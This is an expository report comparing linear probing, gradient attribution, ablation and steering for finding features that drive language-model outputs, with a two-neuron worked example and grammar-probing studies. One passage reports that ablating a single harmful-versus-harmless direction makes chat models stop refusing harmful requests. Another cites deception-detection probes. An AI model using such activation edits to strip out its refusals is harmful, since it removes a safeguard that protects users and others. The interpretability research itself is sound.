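# Comparing gradient-based attribution with linear probing for finding features that drive a model's output

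## What a probe reads and what a gradient measures

Interpretability research is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers have used both linear probing and gradient-based attribution to look for the *features* behind a model's behaviour. A feature is a property of the input, such as "the subject is plural" or "this request is harmful", that a network represents in its internal numbers. A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts from those numbers whether a concept is present. Gradient-based attribution estimates how much each internal number affects a chosen output. The two methods do not always identify the same features.

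### From a prompt to a logit

After the words "The executive that embarrassed the manager", the next word could be "has" but not "have", because the subject is singular. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) traces how Gemma 2B, a small open language model from Google, produces the correct verb form.

Gemma is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. That vector starts the token's *residual stream*, a vector to which every layer adds its result. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing itself and later layers can access earlier layers' results only through it. The stream has hundreds of coordinates in small models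 and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In this report, an *activation* is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token of one input.

Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward (MLP) block, which works on one token at a time. A *neuron* is one coordinate of the activation inside the MLP block. In the plain design, the neuron's value n is the dot product of the residual stream and the neuron's input weights, passed through a nonlinear function. The block then adds n times a fixed output vector to the stream. Gemma's neurons have an extra multiplication, which lets their values go strongly negative as well as positive.

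The model predicts the verb at the last token, "manager", so information about the subject's number has to reach that token from "executive". Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that one attention head in layer 13 moves most of this information. The head's output at the last token separates singular from plural subjects along a single line. Neuron 2069 in the same layer's MLP block responds to that output. Its activation is positive for plural subjects, which favours "are" and "were", and negative for singular subjects, which favours "is" and "has".

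After the last layer, the model computes a *logit* for each of the 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary, which is the token's score before conversion to a probability. Each logit is the dot product of the residual stream with a stored vector for that token (multiply coordinate by coordinate and add up). The target logit is the one a researcher wants to explain. It is often better to explain the difference between two logits, here the logit of "has" minus the logit of "have", because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

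The singular-plural signal in this example is a *direction*, a vector in activation space along which we can measure or shift an activation. There are good reasons to look for directions rather than single coordinates. The residual stream's coordinates have no special status because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, we could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Individual neurons do have a special status, because the nonlinear function acts on each separately, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives two explanations: a model may spread one feature over many neurons, and it may store more features than it has dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis is that each feature nonetheless occupies a direction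 or a small subspace.

The case against using neurons to explain a model's behavior has weakened somewhat. Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of features, largely because neurons looked unpromising. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that explanations built from MLP neurons can be as small as those built from sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement.

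### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe for the subject's number, a researcher collects sentences, labels each one 1 for plural or 0 for singular, runs them through the model, and saves the activation h at one layer. The probe has a weight for every coordinate, collected in a vector w, and a constant b. It calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that p works as a probability. Training adjusts w and b to make p high for the plural sentences and low for the singular ones. The usual penalty is cross-entropy: −log p for an example labelled 1, and −log(1 − p) for one labelled 0. This is ordinary logistic regression, and the language model itself does not change. The vector w is the probe direction.

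*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a layer from the middle of the model and, in the simplest version, averages the score over all tokens. Google DeepMind has put probes of this family with more elaborate architectures into its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes add little computation because the model already computes the activations.

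Researchers test a probe on examples it was not trained on. Accuracy is the share of these examples it classifies correctly at a given threshold. AUROC, often called AUC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports deception probes with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets when training and test examples came from the same dataset.

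If every plural subject in the training sentences came with a plural noun just before the verb, a probe could score perfectly by detecting that noun's number instead of the subject's. Kramár and colleagues had a version of this problem in practice when probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

A simpler way to get a direction is the *mean difference*, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average activation without it. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) computes both the mean difference and probe weights from 50 positive and 50 negative samples, and uses each to change what a model writes.

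Neither calculation involves the model's output. The probe uses only activations and labels, so it would be the same even if no later layer used the direction it found. For this reason, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend treating a successful probe as a source of hypotheses about what the model uses, then testing them causally.

### Gradients and attribution

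A gradient needs no concept labels. It needs a target, which we can call y; for the agreement prompt, y is the logit of "has" minus the logit of "have". The model runs forward once on the prompt. Then a backward pass applies the chain rule of calculus from y back through the layers, using the same procedure that computes gradients in training but leaving the weights alone. The result is a number for every coordinate of every activation along the way:

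gradientᵢ = ∂y/∂hᵢ

Entry i of this *gradient* is the rate at which the output y changes as coordinate i changes slightly. For a direction u of length 1, the rate is the dot product of the gradient with u, so computing the output's sensitivity to a probe's direction doesn't require running the model again.

Sensitivity is about what *could* change the output. *Attribution* estimates what a coordinate did contribute on this particular input, and multiplies the gradient by the activation, or by its difference from a baseline value hᵢ⁰:

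attributionᵢ = (hᵢ − hᵢ⁰) × ∂y/∂hᵢ

If the baseline is zero, the attribution is the activation times the gradient. The baseline can also be an average activation or the activation from a contrasting prompt, such as "The executives that embarrassed the manager".

Neuron 2069 shows the difference. Along its direct route to the logits, ignoring later layers and the rescaling before the final step, the gradient is the dot product of the neuron's output vector with the "has" vector minus the "have" vector. The weights fix this number, which is negative because raising the neuron favours plural verbs. The attribution is this gradient times the neuron's value. On the singular prompt the value is also negative, so the attribution is positive, meaning that the neuron contributed to the model's preference for "has". On the plural prompt the gradient is the same but the value is positive, so the attribution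 is negative. If the neuron's value were zero, its attribution would be zero, although changing it would still change the output.

Attribution estimates how much the output would change if the coordinate were moved to its baseline. The estimate is exact if the network is linear between the two values, but can be far off otherwise. For example, suppose an output rises with slope 1 until a neuron's value reaches 1, then stays flat. At a value of 3, the gradient is zero and so is the attribution, yet setting the neuron to zero would remove its whole effect. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes recommend integrated gradients for such cases, which average the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the actual value. Here the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives the correct contribution of 1. This method needs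 many more passes through the model, and its result still depends on the baseline.

Gemma 2B has some 16,000 neurons in each of 18 MLP blocks. Testing each neuron separately would take almost 300,000 runs for one prompt, while one backward pass estimates the effect of every neuron. Sharkey and colleagues report that such approximations work well in practice as a fast substitute for direct tests. They also list failures, including gradient-based methods whose results hardly depended on the model they were supposed to explain. According to Bau Lab, plain gradients and integrated gradients pass the standard check for this failure, which compares a trained network with a randomly initialised one.

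What gradient attribution finds depends on its target. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), the backward pass starts from the score of a trained probe, not from a logit of the language model. The attribution therefore finds what contributes to the probe's score, and its connection to the model's output is as uncertain as the probe's.

### Ablation and steering

To find out whether a feature has a causal effect, one has to change it and let the rest of the model run.

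*Ablation* sets a neuron, feature or direction to zero or to its average. For a direction u of length 1, zeroing means subtracting the activation's component along it:

h′ = h − (h · u) u

If the output changes, the model was relying on something that the ablation removed. Ferrando and colleagues describe a case in which researchers removed one direction, the mean difference between harmful and harmless instructions, and chat models stopped refusing harmful requests. A null result is harder to interpret, because later components sometimes compensate for a missing one. A positive result can also mislead, because zero may be a value that the neuron never takes in normal operation, and the model may simply be reacting to a strange input. Replacing the activation with its average usually disrupts the model less. Activation patching avoids artificial values by inserting the activation from another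 prompt, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà used it to locate the head in layer 13.

*Steering* adds a direction while the model runs:

h′ = h + αu

where α sets the strength and sign. It tests whether more of the feature is enough to change the output. Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the direction along which the head's output varied most over 50 English examples and added it to the same head's output on Spanish sentences. Singular verbs flipped to plural, and subtracting it flipped plural verbs to singular. The other top predictions stayed mostly as they were, which is reassuring, since a push that is large enough will disturb almost any model. Even a clean result leaves something open. It establishes that the direction can move the output, and it takes an ablation or a patch to find out how much the model depends on it in ordinary use.

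### Three questions for every feature

The experiments in the following sections use different models and different concepts, and they often call different things "finding a feature". It helps to put the same questions to each:

- Does the feature *detect* the concept? Its score should separate labelled examples on held-out data.
- Does it *track* the output? Its score should correlate with what the model does across inputs, including inputs where the model is wrong.
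- Does it *drive* the output? Changing the feature should change what the model does.

A feature that detects the concept is enough for monitoring a model, as long as the correlation holds on the inputs the model will receive in use. But correcting a model requires a feature that drives the output, because suppressing one that merely accompanies a behaviour leaves the behaviour in place.

Detecting and tracking are easy to confuse because they differ only when the model makes mistakes. If Gemma always chose the right verb, any feature that detected the subject's number would also track the verb. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) tested five models that made many mistakes. On 152 held-out samples of Python code, probes on these models classified code as secure or insecure with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.77, while the models themselves scored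 0.49 to 0.52, about chance, when asked for a yes or no. Some of that gap may come from the labelled examples used to train the probes, but the activations clearly held information that did not reach the answer.

A change to the activations can also steer a model well but detect the concept poorly. *AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark that scores methods on both detecting concepts and steering with them. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, on 500 AxBench concepts, a trained shift of the activations steered almost as well as a light form of fine-tuning, scoring 0.867 against 0.914. The same shift had an AUC of only 0.571 when used as a probe.

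Whether a feature drives the output can depend on the prompt. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that responded to the word "green" and looked similar by the usual descriptions. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature was strongly connected to the numerical codes programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

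## A two-neuron example in which the methods agree, partly agree and disagree

Consider a layer with only two neurons. The concept s is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the rest, and could stand for plural and singular subjects. The layer also picks up noise n, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 and is independent of the concept. The neurons' values are

h₁ = s + n

h₂ = n

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) used this setup to explain a common mistake in interpreting brain recordings. In its version, one sensor picks up both a brain signal and the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat.

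The best probe has the weights (1, −1). Its score is h₁ − h₂ = s, so it classifies every input correctly. If the noise is Gaussian, a probe that reads only h₁ misclassifies 16% of inputs. The second neuron contains no information about the concept, and the probe gives it a large weight only because subtracting h₂ removes the noise.

The average activation is (1, 0) when s = +1 and (−1, 0) when s = −1, so the mean difference is (2, 0). This vector points along the first neuron alone, 45 degrees away from the probe's direction.

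### Three possible outputs

Suppose the rest of the network computes a single output z from the two neurons. Each row of the table uses the same data and probe but a different function for z. The last two columns show how much z changes when the activation moves a distance of 1 along each direction.

| Output z | Correlation of probe score with z | Gradient | Cosine of gradient with probe | Unit step along probe | Unit step along mean difference |
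|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ − h₂ | 1 | (1, −1) | 1 | +1.41 | +1 |
| h₁ | 0.71 | (1, 0) | 0.71 | +0.71 | +1 |
| h₂ | 0 | (0, 1) | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |

Adding a vector v to the activation generally changes z by about gradient · v. In this example, the change is exactly gradient · v because each z is linear, and the steering columns follow from this.

When z = h₁ − h₂, the network performs the same subtraction as the probe. The gradient and the probe therefore match, although the gradient is computed from the network's output and the probe is fitted to labels. The probe is also the best steering direction, because no step of length 1 changes a linear output more than a step along its gradient.

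When z = h₁, the methods partly agree. The output contains the concept plus noise that the probe removes, so the probe's score explains half of the variance of z. The gradient now matches the mean difference, which steers better than the probe.

In the last row, the output z is pure noise, and switching s from −1 to +1 does not change it. A step along the probe still reliably lowers z, because the probe has a weight on h₂. A researcher who steered with this probe and saw the output change might wrongly conclude that the network uses the concept.

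*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encoding a concept from relying on it. A model that screens résumés may encode the applicant's gender without basing its score on it. The model relies on gender if changing the gender would change the score. In the two-neuron example, changing the concept from −1 to +1 moves the activation by (2, 0), which is the mean difference. This leaves h₂ unchanged, but a step along the probe lowers it. Steering with the probe therefore shows how the network responds to an activation that changing the concept would not produce.

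Ablating the probe direction can mislead in the same way. Subtracting the activation's component along (1, −1) leaves both neurons with the value n + s/2. The second neuron, which contained only noise, now also contains half of the concept. If z = h₂, the ablation makes the output depend on the concept when it did not before. A new probe on the ablated activations would still classify 69% of inputs correctly if the noise is Gaussian. Ablating the mean difference sets h₁ to zero, leaves h₂ unchanged, and removes the concept completely.

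The mean difference has no component along h₂ here because n is assumed to be independent of s. If the noise in the labelled examples were usually positive when s = +1, the mean difference would have a component along h₂ too, and steering with it could also change an output that does not depend on the concept.

### Filters and patterns

The general form of the best linear probe is the *Fisher discriminant*:

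w = Σ⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference and Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how much each neuron varies, and how each pair varies together, among inputs with the same label. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns the probe away from directions in which inputs of the same class differ a lot. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score separates them better, and logistic regression converges to the same direction with enough data.

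In the two-neuron example, Σ has no inverse because the noise within each class moves both neurons by the same amount. The same problem arises in language models because researchers usually have fewer labelled examples than the activation has dimensions. The standard fix is to add a number λ to the diagonal of Σ, which has the same effect as giving each neuron independent noise of variance λ. The probe then becomes proportional to (1 + λ, −1). It is close to (1, −1) when λ is small, equals (2, −1) when λ is 1, and approaches the direction of the mean difference as λ grows. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) measured reading and steering along a family of directions like this one in language models.

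The uninformative neuron can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the two class averages differ only in the first channel, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The second channel has a correlation of 0.04 with the label, but the Fisher discriminant gives it twice the weight of the first, which raises the correlation between score and label from 0.83 to 0.92.

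Haufe and colleagues call the probe's weights a *filter*, and the direction in which the signal appears in the data a *pattern*. A filter has to both amplify the signal and suppress the noise, and the size of a single weight does not show which of these it does. A surgeon who used a classifier's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. But the filter is the right choice for building a brain-computer interface, where only the accuracy of the score matters.

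They also give a formula that turns a filter into a pattern:

a = Σₕ w

where Σₕ is the covariance of the activations over all inputs, with both classes together. Each entry of a is the covariance between one neuron and the probe's score (for a single probe the overall scale does not matter). In the two-neuron example the score is s, which has a covariance of 1 with h₁ and 0 with h₂. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), the direction of the mean difference. As Sadeghi and Becker show, the formula turns any Fisher discriminant into the mean difference.

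Filter and pattern coincide if the neurons are uncorrelated and vary equally, but otherwise noise can make their directions very different. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) concludes that the noise (the "distractor" in that paper) largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights. For example, reversing the sign of the second neuron, so that h₂ = −n, rotates the best probe by 90 degrees, from (1, −1) to (1, 1), but leaves the pattern at (1, 0).

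Statisticians call a variable like h₂ a *suppressor*. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may still have to adjust the reading for the patient's age. Age then affects the prediction even though it is not associated with the disease.

Gradients are filters too, and they give weight to suppressors in the same way. When z = h₁ − h₂, the gradients for h₁ and h₂ are equal in size. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, regard this as an error and show that it also occurs in nonlinear models. In their example, the label depends on whether two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, have the same sign. A model receives three inputs: s₁ + d, s₂ − d, and the noise d. The best classifier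 recovers the signals by subtracting d from the first input and adding it to the second, then multiplies them. The gradient of this product with respect to the inputs is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂), so the third input, which is pure noise, has a nonzero gradient unless s₁ = s₂.

Their remedy, PatternLocal, approximates the model near the input of interest with a linear one, then applies the filter-to-pattern conversion using training examples from that neighbourhood. In the example, this reduces the importance of the noise input to zero.

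The original attribution was a mistake if the aim was to find where the concept is, since the noise input contains nothing about it. But if the aim was to find what drives the output, the gradient is right, because setting h₂ to zero when z = h₁ − h₂ changes the output from s to s + n. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) gives some support to this reading. For a similar two-variable model, it finds that the pattern gives the suppressor no importance, while pixel flipping and permutation importance give it some. Those two methods alter inputs and measure the change in the model's output or accuracy, so they detect the model's dependence on the suppressor.

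### What changes when the units change

Probe weights and gradients each score an activation h through a dot product, while a steering vector is a displacement added to h. All three are lists of the same length, so this difference is easy to forget.

Rescaling a neuron can change the cosine between the gradient and the probe without changing how strongly the probe's score correlates with the output. If we multiply the second neuron by 10, so that h₂ = 10n, and divide every later weight applied to it by 10, the network still computes the same outputs from the same inputs. The best probe is now (1, −0.1), because subtracting a tenth of the new h₂ cancels the noise. If the output is h₁, the gradient is still (1, 0), and its cosine with the probe rises from 0.71 to 0.995. The two directions now look almost identical, but the probe's score still correlates with the output at 0.71.

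The change of units also changes the effect of steering with the probe. The output that does not depend on the concept is h₂/10 in the new units. A unit step along the probe lowered this output by 0.71 in the old units and lowers it by 0.01 in the new ones. The false positive has nearly vanished, even though the network still computes the same function.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general rule. If an invertible matrix A transforms the activations, displacements also transform by A, while probe weights and gradients transform by the transpose of its inverse. In the example, a displacement's second entry grows tenfold and a probe's second entry shrinks tenfold. The product gradient · v multiplies a score by a displacement, so the two changes cancel and the predicted effect of steering stays the same. The cosine between a probe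 and a gradient compares two scores, whose changes don't cancel, so the cosine can change. Using probe weights as a steering vector has the same problem because it treats a score as a displacement. In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder weights, which calculate how active each feature is, transform like probe weights, while the decoder vectors, which rebuild the activation, transform like displacements.

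In a real network, how much the vectors can be transformed without changing the output depends on where they are. Rotating the residual stream does not affect cosines. An attention head, however, compares query vectors with key vectors through their dot products. In the standard design, a matching transformation of the keys can undo any invertible transformation of the queries, so the cosines among the keys can change without changing the function the network computes. Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights and that the angles in it are facts about that network, but they ask for evidence that the angles are stable across training runs before anyone draws a more general conclusion from them.

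One version of the cosine between a probe w and a gradient g does not depend on units. It replaces the dot product w · g with w · Σₕ g, which weights directions by how much the activations vary along them. After normalisation, it equals the correlation between the two scores across inputs. For the three outputs in the table, it is 1, 0.71 and 0 in any units. The ordinary cosine matched the correlation for h₁ only by coincidence, and for h₂ it was −0.71 when the correlation was 0.

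The ordinary cosine predicts the correlation if activations vary equally in all directions. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) make this kind of assumption for their *coupling coefficient*, which estimates how strongly one output direction's score rises with another's. They tested it on about a million tokens with the language model GPT-Neo-1.3B, comparing a direction for "she" over "he" with one for "her" over "him". At one attention head, the two directions had a cosine of 0.935. Evenly spread activations would give a squared correlation of 0.87, and the measured value was 0.82. The assumption worked fairly well for these two very similar directions, but it fails badly in the two-neuron example.

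Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, look for a better dot product at the model's last layer, where each logit is the dot product of a context vector and a stored word vector. Here too, applying an invertible transformation to the word vectors and a matching one to the context vectors leaves every probability the same, so training does not determine a unique geometry.

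They choose one by its meaning. Two concepts are *causally separable* if each can vary freely without the other. English versus French and male versus female are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A *causal inner product* is one that makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular. Under the further assumption that such concepts are unrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary, they arrive at a simple candidate:

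⟨x, y⟩ = x · C⁻¹ y

where C is the covariance of the word vectors.

This product connects reading with steering. The word vector for "queen" minus the one for "king" is the gradient of the difference between the two logits, so it's a reading vector. Park and colleagues average such differences over many word pairs and multiply the result by C⁻¹ to get a vector they can add to the context. This resembles Haufe and colleagues' conversion of a filter into a pattern, but with a matrix from the vocabulary instead of the covariance of the activations. When Park and colleagues steered the prompt "Long live the" from male to female in LLaMA-2 7B, "queen" overtook "king" as the most likely next word. In their tests of the same direction, the preference between "King" and "king" barely changed.

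Most of the 27 concepts Park and colleagues examined were nearly perpendicular under the new product, but that is weaker evidence than it seems. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) reports the same perpendicularity practically everywhere, including where it should not occur. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and multiplying by an inverse covariance can make them more so. The steering results don't depend on this. But Park and colleagues do not extend their method to intermediate layers, where researchers train most probes, and their conditions allow more than one causal inner product.

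### When the gradient is zero

All the outputs so far were linear, so the gradient was the same at every input. Now let z = min(h₁, 2), which is flat once h₁ passes 2 and so has the problem described in the previous section. Take an input with s = +1 and n = 2, so that h₁ = 3 and z = 2. The gradient and the attribution are both zero, although setting h₁ to zero lowers z by 2. Changing the concept to −1 while keeping the noise would lower both h₁ and z to 1, so the gradient doesn't reflect the concept's effect either.

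With Gaussian noise, the problem affects only the inputs where h₁ exceeds 2, which are about 8% of the total. The gradient averaged over many inputs is therefore about 0.92, and the first neuron still comes out as important. But a researcher who wants to explain one particular output may be looking at one of the affected inputs.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to deal with this. For the straight line from the baseline h⁰ to the actual activation h, the formula is:

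IGᵢ = (hᵢ − hᵢ⁰) × (average of ∂z/∂hᵢ along the line)

With a baseline of 0, this gives 3 × 2/3 = 2, the same as the ablation. With a baseline of 1, the value h₁ would have had under the opposite concept, the gradient is 1 along half of the line, so the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the effect of the concept. The baseline therefore determines which comparison the attribution describes.

The attributions always add up to the difference between the output at h and the output at h⁰. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property *completeness*. They approximate the average with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

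Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how to divide it among several neurons. Suppose the output z is the smaller of two values, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients attribute the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the entire straight path from the baseline. The Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which the two could be switched on, gives each one half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. Ablation can't settle the question, because setting either value to zero brings the output to zero.

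A stretch of the line where the output hardly changes can still affect the result. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) found that such effects were substantial in image classifiers, and that leaving out those stretches made the attributions more faithful to the model. In the two-neuron example, z = h₁ − h₂ stays at 1 as the activations move from (1, 0) to (3, 2), because the concept is +1 throughout and only the noise grows. Integrated gradients still attributes +2 to the first neuron and −2 to the second. These attributions correctly sum to zero, but someone who looks only for large attributions would select both neurons because of noise that cancels out.

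### Concept activation vectors

In 2018, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues combined a probe with a gradient in a method for image classifiers called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", a researcher collects pictures of stripes and random other pictures, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The classifier's weight vector, which points towards the stripes, is the *concept activation vector*. For each zebra picture, the researcher then calculates the derivative of the zebra logit along this vector, which is gradient · u, where u is the vector scaled to length 1. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this derivative is positive.

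The TCAV score improves on the probe alone because it depends on the rest of the network. It also measures the effect of steering slightly along the probe, so it has the same weakness as steering. In the two-neuron example, let z be the class logit. When z = h₁ or z = h₁ − h₂, the derivative is positive for every input and the TCAV score is 1, as it should be. When z = h₂, the logit does not depend on the concept, but the derivative is −0.71 for every input, so the score is 0. This would naturally be interpreted as the concept consistently counting against the class.

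To check against chance findings in TCAV, the researcher retrains the concept vector with different random pictures and compares its scores with those of vectors trained only on random pictures. This check would not catch the error. Every retrained concept vector would be close to (1, −1) and score 0, while the random vectors would score 0 about half the time and 1 otherwise, so the difference would look significant. Replacing the probe with the mean difference solves the problem in this example, because the derivative of z = h₂ along (1, 0) is zero.

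It does not help where the output is flat. If z = min(h₁, 2) and the noise is Gaussian, h₁ is above 2 for about 16% of the inputs with s = +1. The derivative at these inputs is zero in every direction, so TCAV does not count them as positive, even though changing the concept to −1 would lower the logit for nearly all of them.

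## Grammar: whether the model uses what a probe finds

The first systematic tests of whether models use what probes find focused on grammar. Researchers had plenty of text with grammatical labels, and probes did very well on it. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of interpretability research on syntax, covers 147 studies that used probes. Most of the early tests used BERT, a transformer that reads a whole sentence and predicts hidden words in it.

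### Control tasks

High accuracy can come from the probe instead of from grammatical information in the model. The word "the" is always a determiner, so a probe that can recognise the word only has to memorise its label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, kept that tag wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict the tags. They define a probe's *selectivity* as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this *control task*.

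On the language model ELMo, a linear probe classified 97.2% of words correctly on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control. Its selectivity was only 4.5, so its accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that the word is easier to identify there.

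*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks do not resemble language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether all of the control accuracy comes from the probe. Its own method scored 74% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although its other tests suggested otherwise.

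Researchers still use adapted versions. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early positions in the chain, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. On average, the real probes' AUROC was higher than that of these controls by 0.28 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

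A control task can show that a probe detects more than word identity or position, but not whether the later layers use the information.

### Amnesic probing

To test whether BERT uses the information a probe finds, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed that information in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe on BERT's activations, removed the directions it used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did clearly better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure, called *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), needs the repetition because removing one probe's direction usually leaves the concept detectable, as in the two-neuron example. They then had BERT predict words from the remaining activations.

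The test had two controls. The first removed the same number of random directions, since any large change can harm a model. The second restored the correct grammatical labels and retrained the word-prediction step. If accuracy recovered, the missing labels were enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

The table shows results for the last layer, in percent. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so accuracy before any removal was 94%. BERT's activations have 768 coordinates.

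| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation (e.g. subject, object) | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
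| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes detected the starts and ends of phrases far better than guessing, but removing this information did not make word prediction worse. Probes were least accurate on dependency relations, but removing those hurt word prediction the most. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance to the task was close to zero (0.09).

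That correlation is weak evidence. With only six properties, it would have had to be almost 0.9 to be statistically significant. The number of directions removed also ranged from 22 to 738, and Elazar and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the properties by importance. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because one property that is easy to detect but has no effect when removed is enough to show that detection doesn't imply use.

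Even this result applies only to the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries from some middle layers did reduce accuracy. The layer where a probe succeeds can also differ from the layer where the information matters. With the word visible, probes identified the coarse part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing it reduced word-prediction accuracy most at layer 11, by 41 percentage points.

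The loss also varied across words. With the word hidden, removing coarse part-of-speech information from the last layer lowered accuracy from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. After the removal, BERT often replaced function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate". This makes it more plausible that the removal affected grammatical information specifically.

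### Does removal damage other information?

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue that a drop in accuracy after INLP does not show that the model used the concept. Suppose some coordinates encode only the concept and classify every example perfectly, while others encode only what the model needs for its main task. The probe may still use the task coordinates, because training favours a classifier with a large *margin*, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. If the task coordinates happen to separate those nearest examples, giving these coordinates some weight widens the margin.

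Removing the probe's direction then mixes the concept with the task information. In one of their illustrations, a classifier predicts a person's profession and ignores gender. After one round of INLP, two people with the same profession but different genders can end up on opposite sides of the profession boundary. The classifier becomes less accurate and starts to depend on gender. Further rounds keep shrinking the activations and can eventually destroy all the information in them.

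One reply is to remove less. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can do better than guessing exactly when the average activation is the same for every label. It then derives the smallest change to the activations that achieves this. For a concept with two labels, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − Δμ × (w · (h − m)) / (w · Δμ)

where m is the average activation, Δμ the mean difference and w the Fisher discriminant. The formula uses the filter to measure the concept and subtracts it along the pattern. In the two-neuron example, it changes (s + n, n) to (n, n), so the concept is gone and the noise is intact. Ablating the mean difference, by contrast, also deleted the noise from the first neuron.

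LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's activations to erase 18 part-of-speech tags, while INLP removed 360. The two methods also gave different results for where BERT uses the tags. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, whereas LEACE had little effect until layer 8 and its largest at layer 11. LEACE's later peak is more credible, since INLP removed hundreds of dimensions at each layer.

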